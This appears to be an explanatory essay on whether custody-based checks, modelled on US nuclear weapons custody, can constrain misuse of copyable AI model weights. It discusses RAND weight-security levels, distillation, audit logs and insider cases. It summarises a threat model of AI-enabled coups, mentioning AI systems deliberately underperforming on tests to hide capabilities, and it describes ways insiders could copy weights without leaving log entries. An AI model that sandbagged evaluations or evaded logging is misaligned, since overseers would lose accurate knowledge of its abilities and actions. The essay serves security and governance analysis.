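# Copyable model weights and checks that rest on custody

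## What is a custody-based check, and what must be true of the thing held?

A custody-based check makes a dangerous act depend on two parties, one with the authority to order the act and another that holds something required to carry it out. Suppose a general may order the use of a bomb, but a civilian agency keeps the bomb in its vault. The general's order achieves nothing until the agency opens the vault, so the agency can refuse, or at least stall and ask questions. Governments have used such checks to guard weapons against the people who command them. The same idea now comes up for the most capable AI systems, whose essential part is a computer file.

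The party that holds the thing must also lack something needed to use it. An agency that held atomic bombs and had its own bombers and crews could act alone, so the arrangement would only have moved the danger from one party to another. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), once top secret, describes such a split in the summer of 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The air force had B-29 bombers in Europe, while a civilian commission kept the atomic bombs in the United States. Neither could have mounted an atomic attack without the other.

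An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in a computer file. Anyone who has that file and the right software and chips can run the model without the company that trained it.

Insiders are a harder problem than outside thieves because their positions already bring them close to the thing being held. At an AI company, they include executives, the engineers who train and run the models, staff at the cloud firm that stores the weights, and officials who can demand access. Access controls do little to stop these people because the controls are designed to let them in. Insiders meet resistance only when someone they don't command holds something they need.

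Custody means physical or technical possession. Ownership is legal title, and authority is the right to decide what happens to the thing. A bank may have custody of a client's gold while the client owns it and a court has authority to order its sale. If one person has all three, there is no check. In May 1948 the Military Liaison Committee, which linked the American armed forces to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, listed what custody of an atomic weapon involved: accounting for the weapons and their parts, protecting them, inspecting them, repairing them, and making them available for training and scientific study. The list did not include authority to use a weapon, which belonged to the president.

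Use control locks a thing so that it will not work without authorisation, whoever possesses it. A thief can tow away a car with an immobiliser but cannot drive it. Where custody becomes impractical, use control may partly replace it, which is roughly what happened with American nuclear weapons.

### American nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1967

On 13 July 1945, at the site of the first atomic test in New Mexico, an army general signed a receipt for the plutonium, which formally transferred it from the Los Alamos scientists to the army. This was the first transfer of custody over the nuclear part of a weapon, and a dispute over who should have such custody in peacetime ran for the next two decades.

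Congress placed atomic weapons in civilian custody through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The army's preferred bill would have kept the atomic programme under military control. According to the Arms Control Association, the programme's scientists opposed that bill and found an ally in Senator Brien McMahon, who proposed a five-member civilian commission. McMahon's bill became the Act, which made the new Atomic Energy Commission responsible for developing, manufacturing and keeping atomic weapons. The commission took over the existing stockpile in the last weeks of that year. The president could direct it to deliver weapons to the armed forces, so the check constrained the military but not the president.

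The armed forces wanted custody of the bombs back. General Kenneth Nichols drafted their case in 1948, arguing for unity of command. He said that soldiers must handle their weapons to know them, and that divided control invites confusion in an emergency. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, opposed the transfer, and Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued that the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain. On 21 July Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to order the transfer. Truman refused. In a public statement three days later he called custody, along with the rest of the atomic programme, "the proper function of the civil authorities". He confirmed the refusal in a letter that Forrestal received on 6 August, giving reasons that included public policy and the close tie between custody and weapons research. According to Arms Control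 Today (2025), Truman also objected that these were not "military" weapons, since they were "used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people."

Civilian custody was weaker in practice than in law. At one storage site, code-named Baker, the commission had eleven people and the military about 500, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons under the commission's supervision. The commission's real control came from the design of the bombs. The fissile core of an early weapon was a separate capsule that a crew inserted before use, and the rest of the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion without it. Different custodians could therefore keep the two parts in different places. In the summer of 1950, after the Korean War broke out, Truman let the military store non-nuclear assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The capsules stayed with the commission in the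 United States, ready to follow by air.

Complete separation lasted less than a year. In April 1951 Truman approved transferring a small number of nuclear components to the air force, which moved them to Guam in late June. The commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, heard of the request indirectly and found that the president had already decided. President Eisenhower went further in June 1953, when he allowed the military to hold as many capsules abroad as there were assemblies already there, at places where the United States could decide alone.

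From August 1955, Eisenhower also required any weapon with a yield above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, to remain in the commission's custody even at a military base. Under the rules, nobody could insert a capsule into such a weapon without the express approval of the commission's custodian, who had to be present. Few arrangements come closer to textbook custody, but this one was hard to carry out. Civilian custodians had to travel with the weapons, and on a warship their presence could tell an enemy what was aboard. The commission therefore named the commanding officers of bases and ships as its representatives, a practice that covered every dispersed site by February 1957. This made the officers who might want to use the weapons responsible for withholding them. Meanwhile, a procedure of April 1956 made the transfer of all finished weapons automatic once certain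 commanders declared a defense emergency. In February 1959 Eisenhower ended the special treatment of high-yield weapons and gave the military custody of all weapons at its bases, about 82 per cent of the stockpile.

Changes in weapon design also made separate custody harder. Around this time the laboratories turned to sealed-pit weapons, which leave the factory with the fissile core already inside the explosive assembly, so there was no capsule to store in another building. For weapons that did not have to be fired quickly, American custodians could still hold back an arming plug, without which the weapon would not detonate, and in Europe they did so for warheads that allied troops were to fire. But the Thor and Jupiter missiles stood ready with their warheads fitted, and removing a vital part would have delayed launch too long, so American control depended on one of two launch keys. Allied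 aircraft on alert raised the same difficulty. Congressman Chet Holifield accepted in 1960 that guarding an aircraft on the ground was nearly as safe as posting a soldier outside a bunker, but he thought American possession ended when the aircraft took off.

Holifield led a congressional group to Europe to inspect these arrangements. In a report that reached the new Kennedy administration early in 1961, the group proposed permissive action links for all nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. A permissive action link is a coded switch that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The idea was already circulating in the Pentagon. A summary of a State Department memorandum of 16 July 1961, reproduced by OpEdNews, covers proposals for mechanical and electronic interlocks and describes the electronic ones as years away. In June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum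 160, which ordered the links for weapons in NATO commands, and a later authorisation gave priority to weapons on quick-reaction alert.

With a coded lock, a soldier can guard a bomb, load it and fly with it while someone else holds the power to arm it. The code is only information, so anyone who learns it can pass it on. But the authorities can change a leaked code, and it is useless without a bomb to enter it into, so the lock still relies on the physical object. Looking back at 1961, the Department of Defense historians judged that their department had won the fight for custody and was about to lose the larger fight over control.

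After that, civilian custody mattered little. By 1966 the commission was to keep 1,800 weapons, about six per cent of the stockpile, at sites that the military ran. Glenn Seaborg, its chairman, pointed out that a full transfer would save 36 posts and $293,000 a year. President Johnson directed the transfer in February 1967, and the two sides signed the agreement in March. Peter Feaver's *Guarding the guardians* follows custody through a wider study of civilian control, and treats where a weapon sits and how ready it is to fire as operational decisions. On that view, it is unsurprising that speed took priority over civilian custody, because the time for a decision had shrunk from hours to minutes and a custodian who must travel, inspect and consent is slow.

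### Artillery in India after 1857

Custody also works with ordinary weapons. Before the outbreak of 1857, the East India Company, through which Britain ruled much of India, had about 280,000 men in its army, most of them Indian and about 45,000 European, according to *Indian Polity*, a nineteenth-century account of the administration. Most of the Indian troops of the Bengal Army then mutinied. After putting down the revolt, the British brought in more European soldiers, and a commission under Major-General Peel, the war secretary, advised on the make-up of the new army. *Composition of the British Army after the Mutiny* notes that the government followed the commission's recommendations only approximately.

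The commission wanted European gunners for the artillery. Sir Charles Wood, the minister for India, described the practice to the Commons on 6 March 1865, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The artillery was generally European wherever troops were quartered. Indian gunners served where the British thought the sun too dangerous for white troops, in small parties scattered across the country, with only two or three guns in any one place.

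The British could tolerate some cannon in other hands because those cannon were few and far apart, and one at a single station was no help to a mutineer hundreds of miles away. The Indian regiments kept their own weapons, so they could still rebel, but they lacked the means to win a siege or a pitched battle against an army with cannon. This kind of check isn't inherently democratic, since it held generals to civilian rule in Washington and a conquered population to foreign rule in India.

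### Four conditions

Both cases depended on physical facts about bombs and guns so obvious that few people at the time had reason to state them. If the thing in custody is something else, each of these facts becomes a condition it must meet for the check to work.

The thing held must be rivalrous, meaning that while one party has it, others do not. While a capsule was in the custodian's compartment, it was not in the bomb. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained about this in April 1956, because an aircraft that left a threatened base with an incomplete weapon would have to land again before it could strike. The 500 soldiers at site Baker handled atomic bombs as part of their daily work and learned a great deal about them, but that knowledge did not give any of them a bomb.

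The holder must also be able to count the thing held. Accounting comes first in the 1948 list of custodial duties, and a 1953 directive required a central record of the status and location of every weapon in military hands at all times. The numbers were so sensitive that Eisenhower's aides left them out of the letters he signed and put them on a separate key. A count shows when an object is missing. If the books show thirteen bombs, as they did in April 1947, and the vault contains twelve, one is missing and the search can begin. The count also puts a limit on the damage, because a thief who has taken one bomb has only that one.

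The third requirement is that taking the thing back restores the earlier position, whether the custodian released it by mistake or a crisis has passed. American rules of the late 1950s required commanders to be able to withdraw weapons from foreign soil at once, at any time. Earlier rules limited the number at some overseas bases to what the forces there could remove quickly in an emergency. After a base sends its bombs home, its crews and planners still have their training and plans, but they have no bombs to use.

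Finally, the act must be impossible without the thing. This depends on what else the other party can get hold of. The 1946 Act closed off one substitute by placing production with the commission, so that the armed forces could make their own weapons only if the president authorised it. Capsules closed off another, because the assemblies overseas were inert without them. The condition later failed, first because sealed pits removed the separable part and then because the military held so many complete weapons. By the mid-1960s it had about 94 per cent of the stockpile, so it could have fought even if the commission had locked away every weapon it still held. In India the condition held only in a weaker form, since the thing held was necessary for a revolt to succeed but not for one to begin. Many real checks are probably of this weaker sort, and they can still be worth having.

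A check can fail even when the thing held meets all four conditions, because its keeper also needs enough independence to refuse and enough time to do so. The base commander who also served as the commission's custodian had no independence, and automatic transfer left no time. Yet the commission could still use its position when it chose. On 7 February 1961 its acting chairman told Kennedy that it would defer a large transfer, which Eisenhower had ordered four days before leaving office, so that Kennedy could review it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff protested. Kennedy approved the plan about three months later, on 20 May, with limits on weapons for allied forces.

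### Why the question arises for AI

Anyone who wants to seize a country by force has so far needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and each of them can refuse. Their labour is rather like an item in custody, because nobody else can use it if they withhold it, and without enough of it the coup fails. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that AI could end this dependence. It considers how a small group, perhaps a single person, could seize power using AI systems that surpass top human experts in weapons design, cyber attack, strategy and persuasion.

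One of the three dangers in Forethought's report, that a few people might gain exclusive access to such systems, bears directly on custody. Forethought expects this to happen partly because the number of leading AI projects will shrink, as training costs rise and AI that can do AI research lets the front-runner pull away. Governments might also merge projects for security. Access would then narrow further inside the surviving projects. When the report appeared, many employees could use powerful internal versions of models with few safeguards. As the systems become more dangerous, companies will have good reason to restrict that access, but a chief executive can demand an exemption for productivity, and a head of state can cite national security. If AI systems also take over the research, the staff who would have noticed this may no longer be there.

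Access matters because a company could run so many copies. Forethought estimates that by 2030 the number could reach millions or billions for a human-level system, if the software is as efficient as the human brain for a given amount of computation. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening. A leader with such systems might design weapons without a workforce that could leak the plan, or break into military machines that others had already deployed. The leader might also hide the systems' capabilities by having them do badly on tests.

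Much of this is conjecture, as Forethought acknowledges. The systems it has in mind were far more capable than those of April 2025, and its illustrations are invented scenarios. The claim about access inside a company needs the fewest assumptions, since it rests on the familiar fact that chief executives can usually get their staff to give them what they ask for. It would hold for a moderately dangerous system as well as for a superhuman one.

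If people can no longer check their leaders by withholding their labour, a state that wants to keep such a check must give them something else to withhold. Model weights are the obvious candidate because no one can run the model without them, but anyone who can read the file can also copy it. Forethought recommends security strong enough to stop even a company's own senior executives from reaching models without safeguards. It also recommends that several independent parties be able to use the most capable systems, so that no group has sole access. These recommendations are compatible as long as the independent parties can use a model without receiving its weights. If each party is sent the file, each one adds another place from which it can leak.

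## How do model weights differ from a weapon under lock?

If the Atomic Energy Commission's custodian refused to release a nuclear capsule, the general went without one. Refusing to release model weights can achieve nothing, because the person asking may already have a copy of the file.

1. A custody-based check needs a rivalrous item. No remedy changes this. A state can only choose something else to hold, such as the chips on which models run.
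2. Model weights are not rivalrous. Anyone who can read the file can write a second one, and the original stays where it was. Copy protection and secure hardware attack this premise by trying to let people use the weights without being able to read them. Limits on outbound data attack it by making the second file slow to write.
3. A copy leaves no gap in the store. A custodian who counts the files afterwards finds them all there. Audit logs attack this premise, since a log can record that someone read the file even though nothing is missing.
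4. A copy works as well as the original. Dividing a key among several parties attacks this premise, because an encrypted copy stays useless until enough of them agree to unlock it.
5. Therefore anyone who has a copy can run the model, whatever the custodian decides.

The conclusion also depends on the person having once been able to read the file, or knowing somebody who could. One occasion is enough, and it can come long before any dispute. After the army handed over its atomic stockpile in 1946, it had no bombs. If an AI company handed its weights to a public custodian, the company and any engineer who had worked with the file could still keep copies. The company might promise to delete everything, but an inspector who found one disk empty would not know whether other disks held copies. Custody over weights therefore has to begin before anyone who might need checking has read them, which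 for a company's own model means before training ends.

### Rivalrous and excludable goods

Economists have a vocabulary for the difference between a bomb and a file. Paul Samuelson laid the ground for it in 1954, in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*, where he separated goods that people must share out from goods that everyone can enjoy in full. Suppose there are X loaves of bread and n people. Their portions add up to the total:

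X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

With what Samuelson called a collective consumption good, one person's use takes nothing away from another's, so each person's portion equals the total:

X = x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ

When there is only one bomb, the general can't have it while the custodian does. Model weights can be copied, so the custodian and the general can each have the complete file.

Paul Romer gave the two properties their usual names in *Endogenous Technological Change*, a 1990 article on economic growth. A good is rival, or rivalrous, if one person's use of it prevents another's. It is excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. Rivalry depends on the nature of the good, while excludability depends on technology and law. Romer's examples included computer code, which is not rival, though its owner can make it excludable through copyright or copy protection.

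An AI company excludes people from its weights by keeping them secret, which takes continuous work. Possessing a bomb is enough to keep others from using it, but weights are a file that can be copied, so their owner needs passwords, guards and locked networks that keep out everyone who could otherwise reach the file, for as long as it matters. Copyright adds little protection, since someone planning to seize a government is unlikely to be deterred by an infringement suit.

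A leak of model weights is usually permanent. A laboratory cannot cancel a stolen file the way authorities could cancel a leaked arming code, and changing its passwords will not stop a copy already outside from running. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

Romer drew a further consequence that matters here. Suppose a factory's output F depends on a design, A, and on rivalrous inputs such as machines and workers, X. To double its output the firm builds a second factory, but it can use the same design in both:

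F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

Someone who has stolen one copy of a model's weights can get twice as much work out of the model by doubling their chips and electricity, without stealing the weights again. Unlike the number of missing bombs, the number of stolen copies therefore doesn't limit the possible damage.

### How long does it take to copy the file?

The size of the file might restore some of the protection that its nature takes away. RAND assumed as much when it studied how to secure weights, reasoning that the most capable models are so large that theft is easier to monitor or prevent. How much protection this gives is a matter of arithmetic:

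copying time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ link speed in bits per second

A model's weights are made up of individual numbers called parameters. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. Copying it over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second takes a little over 13 minutes.

Some models are larger. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to hfviewer's guide *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026). Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 TB at one byte each. But Moonshot trained the model to work with weights in a four-bit format, as the chip maker NVIDIA notes. That format uses roughly half a byte per parameter, so the file is about 1.4 TB, plus some overhead.

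| File | Home connection, 100 megabits a second | Fast link, 10 gigabits a second | Data-centre link, 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at one byte (1 TB) | 22 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Kimi K3 at one byte (2.8 TB) | 62 hours | 37 minutes | under 4 minutes |
| Kimi K3 at half a byte (1.4 TB) | 31 hours | 19 minutes | under 2 minutes |

Real transfers take longer than these full-speed times. Still, the file fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. Weights can also be compressed, so a thief can take a smaller version that performs nearly as well.

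The table shows that file size hinders some people much more than others. An outsider who has to copy the file over a narrow, closely watched connection needs hours or days, which gives the defenders time to notice. An engineer on the company's own network may need only minutes. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), a commentary on what a secret government AI project would require, calls copying such files trivial for anyone with unthrottled access. That seems right, so size protects least against the insiders whom a custody-based check is supposed to restrain.

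Kimi K3 also illustrates non-rivalry on a large scale. Moonshot released the weights for anyone to download, and it still has them, as does everyone who downloaded them. There is no point in guarding a model that anyone can download, so RAND left such models out of its study.

Copying a model also costs very little compared with training it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Unlike a second atomic bomb of the same design, which needed as much plutonium as the first, a second copy of GPT-4 needs only some disk space. To run the copy, a thief also needs computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might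 be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

A copy may even suit its holder better than the original. A company that runs its own model can monitor what users ask and block dangerous requests, but those controls run on the company's servers and are not part of the copied file. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centres, pointed out that whoever has the weights can also remove the safety training the company added before release. The holder of an unauthorised copy gets none of the company's later improvements, but that matters less to someone who needs the model for a few weeks than to a business that wants to compete for years.

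### Where plaintext weights exist

Encryption protects model weights while they are stored on a disk or sent between machines, but ordinary chips need unencrypted weights to calculate with them. Unencrypted, or plaintext, weights therefore exist wherever someone trains, studies or runs a model.

Copies of a model's weights start to accumulate before training ends. A large training run takes weeks or months, and engineers save the weights at intervals so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. Each saved version, called a checkpoint, is a complete model, and the late ones are nearly as capable as the final one. After training, researchers load the weights to adjust and study them, and the company loads them onto inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests. Many of these servers are in data centres run by cloud companies, whose staff maintain the hardware. Some customers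 run a model on their own premises, so they have a copy too. RAND lists similar environments in which a company must protect its weights: training, research, the company's own internal use, the public service and customers' sites.

There are also copies that nobody means to keep. RAND mentions backups, checkpoints left over from training, and files that a researcher copied for a week and forgot. Its examples come from outside AI. A laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held personal records of 17.5 million people. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped a memory stick in the street. It held unencrypted details of security patrols and the arrangements for protecting the Queen. Both losses could have happened even if the main store was secure. According to Thiergart, weights were still sometimes on researchers' own machines and laptops in May 2025, though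 she expected companies to end the practice.

A nuclear weapon can stay in storage permanently and still serve its purpose, which is mostly to deter, but model weights are useful only when someone runs them. Each time a company opens another data centre or signs another on-site customer, it makes another copy of the weights, and somebody there has administrative control of the machines. Commercial pressure pushes an AI company to put its weights in more places, while a custodian wants them in as few as possible.

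RAND studied how companies should protect their model weights, drawing on interviews with about thirty experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover, and found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of them somewhere. It also described five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 5 should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND thought nobody could yet achieve Level 5.

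Much of the advice is to keep fewer copies and let fewer people read them. At Level 2, a company keeps its weights on servers and off laptops, and either prevents stray copies or regularly searches its network for them. At Level 3, it keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and even authorised staff work through software that does not let them read the file directly. At Level 5, it keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. That is a large exception, given that Sella Nevo, who led the study, told AI Frontiers that nobody had a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers could not extract its weights.

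Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company reduces the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Nevo has argued that the cut would be less disruptive than it sounds, because most work in a lab does not require direct access to the full weights of the best model.

For insider threats, the details of the levels matter more than the totals. RAND says that Level 2 does not address insiders, although they are among the biggest risks at that level. Level 3 does, but it is aimed at people such as disgruntled employees, and some of its rules rely on the leadership. Several people must approve each deliberate copy of the full weights, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. This would stop an engineer who acts alone, but if the executives are the ones who need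 checking, the rule gives them part of the decision, as with the base commanders who doubled as custodians. Experts also told RAND that a few staff, sometimes in legal or operations departments, may have emergency access to everything, including all the encryption keys. At Level 4, RAND wants a security team with the power to put security ahead of the wishes of others in the company. Such a team is closer to a real custodian, although it still works for the company.

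There is little public information on which security levels the laboratories have reached. Thiergart co-leads a group of about forty people from across the industry who want American laboratories to be able to reach Level 5. She said in May 2025 that the companies did not state their levels publicly. She estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing Level 2 and moving into Level 3, with a few perhaps starting on Level 4 and some well behind. This was an informal estimate by an advocate of stronger security, and it is now more than a year old.

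A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), was hardly more definite. It extended the five levels to cover research methods as well as weights, and estimated that most leading developers might already be implementing the lower levels' measures and that developers could probably begin on Level 3 straight away. If both estimates are roughly right, many laboratories have built their defences mainly against outsiders and are only now reaching the level meant to guard against their own staff.

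### Smallpox, a copyable thing in custody

Smallpox is a test of the premises because governments have tried to keep the virus in custody even though it can multiply. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world destroyed or gave up their samples, and since the 1980s only two sites have officially held the virus. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and the other, which moved from Moscow, is at a state laboratory in Siberia. A WHO committee reviews research proposed at either site, so the laboratories that hold the virus do not have sole control over how it is used.

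The smallpox virus is not rivalrous, since a laboratory can pass on a sample and keep its own. The two official stocks could therefore be complete and correctly counted while others existed elsewhere. In July 2014 a scientist clearing a storeroom on the campus of the National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s, and tests showed that two still contained viable virus. The official account of where the virus was had been wrong for about thirty years, and no inspection in Atlanta or Siberia could have shown it. The find supports two of the premises, because the extra stock had left no gap anywhere and some of it still worked.

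In 2017, a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from published sequence data. This also weakened custody, because even if inspectors could find every vial, they would no longer control the only route to a virus of this family.

Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since 1978, so custody of a copyable thing can coincide with decades of safety. It is hard to say how much custody contributed, because few people have wanted the virus, anyone who released it would also endanger their own side, and handling it takes a laboratory and unusual skill.

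Model weights lack most of these natural protections. Many companies and governments would like to have a rival's best model, whoever holds the model can direct it at chosen targets, and running it takes rented chips and ordinary engineering. The smallpox record is therefore weak evidence that custody would keep weights secure, though it suggests that imperfect custody can be worth having when few people are trying to get around it.

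### The same capability without the file

AI has cases similar to horsepox. Someone who never has access to the weights may still be able to get a similar capability. The last of the four conditions then fails, because the act no longer requires the thing in custody.

One way to copy a model's abilities without taking its weights is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model, usually a smaller one, to give similar answers. The new model has different weights and resembles the original only in its behavior, although AI Frontiers describes distillation as a partial reconstruction of the weights. The developer needs an ordinary customer's access, a model to start from and enough chips to train it. The company that owns the strong model sells access to its answers, so it cannot simply lock them away.

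RAND counted distillation among its 38 routes, alongside extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to calculate its weights. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that queries alone could recover a small part of a commercial language model. Companies can limit how many questions each account may ask, but RAND notes that someone with an employee's credentials might be able to reset a customer's counter.

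Nevo's comparison with cryptography explains why models are hard to protect. After decades of trial and error, cryptographers know that a machine can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it. Nobody has comparable assurance about models. Each answer carries a little information about the system that produced it, so a model that serves the public leaks some of its ability through ordinary use.

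DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the usual example. OpenAI, a competitor, has alleged that DeepSeek built its R1 model using answers from OpenAI's o1. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, with part of DeepSeek's success, along with other technical innovations. They report that its models competed with leading American ones on several tests after using about a tenth of the computing power and budget. But the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for the final training run of its V3 model left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek may have saved a good deal by imitation, but it was also a well-equipped laboratory that could have done much of the work anyway.

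The other way is to learn how the model was made. An algorithmic insight, as the RAND team uses the term, is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a good method can substitute for many chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights are small enough to leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Experts at their workshop thought that even one as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak in an overheard phone call.

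Methods are even harder to keep in custody than weights. A company can at least try to gather its weights in a few buildings, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and the memories of current and former staff. The RAND team found 44 routes by which methods could leak. Most also apply to weights, but six were new, among them drawing out employees in conversation, hiring former staff and reading over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human sources. They recommended dividing research into compartments so that few people know everything, much as the Manhattan Project did at Los Alamos. At the highest levels this would mean travel restrictions and a ban on remote work, and the experts disagreed sharply about whether that would be worth it.

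Stolen methods and stolen weights are useful to different people. Anyone with the weights and enough chips to run them can use the model the same day. A method lets its holder build models, including better ones later, but only if the holder also has computing power, data and skilled engineers. Someone without these could sell the method to someone who has them.

For the insiders whom a custody-based check is meant to restrain, imitating the model or using leaked methods is usually slower than copying the weights. A chief executive or minister who could not get the weights would need a second training project, with its own chips, engineers and months of work, and everyone involved would have a chance to notice and refuse. Copying the file takes one accomplice with access, or none if the insider can already read it. A rival state, however, may already have laboratories and engineers at work,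 so a leaked method or a few million collected answers could help it immediately.

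## Would anyone know that a copy had been made?

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory won't reveal a theft. A custodian who suspects one has to consult records of what people did with the file, and those records will miss the copying if the record-keeping didn't cover it.

If a bomb is stolen from a vault, a count will come up short whether the thief cut through a wall, bribed a guard or used a valid pass. An audit log records who read, moved or used something, but only at points where someone has set up recording. If someone copies model weights anywhere else, the log shows nothing unusual.

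### What an audit log records

An operating system can record a program's request to open a file before granting it. A typical entry gives the account, the machine, the time, the name of the file and whether the program read or changed it. Network equipment can also record how much data left the building and where it went. The machine then sends its entries to a separate server that other people control, so an engineer who runs the first machine can't delete them. Analysts and software search the entries for anything odd, such as a server sending out far more data than its customers could have asked for.

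Copying weights is hard to detect from file access logs because every legitimate use starts with reading the file. An inference server loads the model each time it starts, so a company with thousands of servers generates thousands of normal reads of the complete file. The log records that a program read the weights into memory, but usually not what the program did with them there. The server's administrator may be able to copy them out of memory without opening the file again.

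Someone can copy the weights without leaving a log entry by removing a backup disk, reading the storage through maintenance tools that work beneath the operating system, or switching off the logging for an hour. The missing hour might raise suspicion, but logs also have gaps for innocent reasons. A company can block many of these methods once it has thought of them. The staff who set up the logging know best what it doesn't record, and a custody-based check has to cover them too.

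### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An insider might also alter the log afterwards. Cryptography offers a good remedy for this, based on a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone changes the data. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every later one. Anyone who wrote down the final hash can recompute the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches. An administrator could still rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards, so a copy of the final hash has to be kept somewhere the administrator can't reach. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who proposed linking records in this way in 1991, later founded a company that printed a hash every week in the *New York Times*,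 so anyone falsifying its records would also have had to change old newspapers in libraries.

A public transparency log goes further, because anyone can inspect it. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created more than 500 false ones. DigiNotar revoked those it found but missed one for Google's domain, which somebody used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google engineers responded by designing public logs that arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. A browser or auditor can confirm that a certificate is in the log by checking one hash per level of the tree, or about 30 hashes for a billion entries. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

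These methods protect entries that already exist. The certificate system also gives companies a strong reason to make entries, because since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates without proof of logging, which makes an unlogged certificate nearly useless. But an unlogged copy of model weights runs as well as any other, unless the chips won't run it. An inspector can use an intact hash chain to confirm that nobody has removed an entry, but not to detect a read that was never logged.

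### The Walker spy ring

A Cold War spy case shows that copying can go on for a long time while the inventory stays correct. In late 1967 John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, went to the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell secrets. The most valuable were key lists, which gave the settings for the navy's cipher machines. Walker handled the lists as part of his job, so he could take one from the safe, photograph it and put it back. The navy numbered the lists, made custodians sign for them and recorded their destruction after use. These records could all be accurate while Soviet intelligence read the photographs.

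The Soviet Union probably had the machines too, since North Korea had captured the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship carrying cipher equipment, in January 1968. Cipher designers assume that an enemy will get the machine, so they rely on the key remaining secret. Before Walker left the navy in 1976, he recruited another navy radioman, Jerry Whitworth, and he later recruited his brother and his son. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, told American officials that the Soviets had deciphered more than a million messages.

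Walker's former wife, Barbara, exposed the ring after inventories had failed to. She had known about the spying for years when she told the FBI in November 1984, and agents arrested Walker the following May.

Key lists were in one way easier to protect than weights, because each list covered only the messages of its own period. Walker and Whitworth had to keep photographing new lists to remain useful, which gave the navy hundreds of chances to catch them. Someone who steals a model's weights needs to copy them only once, because the copy keeps working.

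### Linwei Ding at Google

The navy's paper records could show only that the lists were in place. Google recorded much more about its staff, but one of its software engineers, Linwei Ding, still took confidential files for almost a year. He had joined in 2019 and worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes Google's precautions. The company logged employees' file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and a data loss prevention system monitored certain transfers in and out of its network. Google also gathered badge scans, login addresses and two-factor records in a database that software and analysts regularly searched for signs of trouble. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, the security team received an alert. Google restricted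 the most sensitive documents to staff who needed them for their work, including Ding.

According to the indictment, Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) and more than 1,000 in a later indictment. The trade secrets were design documents and specifications for Google's chips and data-centre systems, and for the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They did not include model weights.

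Google did notice a later upload within days, when Ding, then in China, sent more files to a second personal account in early December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy. He did not mention the earlier files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises trial evidence that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so the download must have come after he signed the statement.

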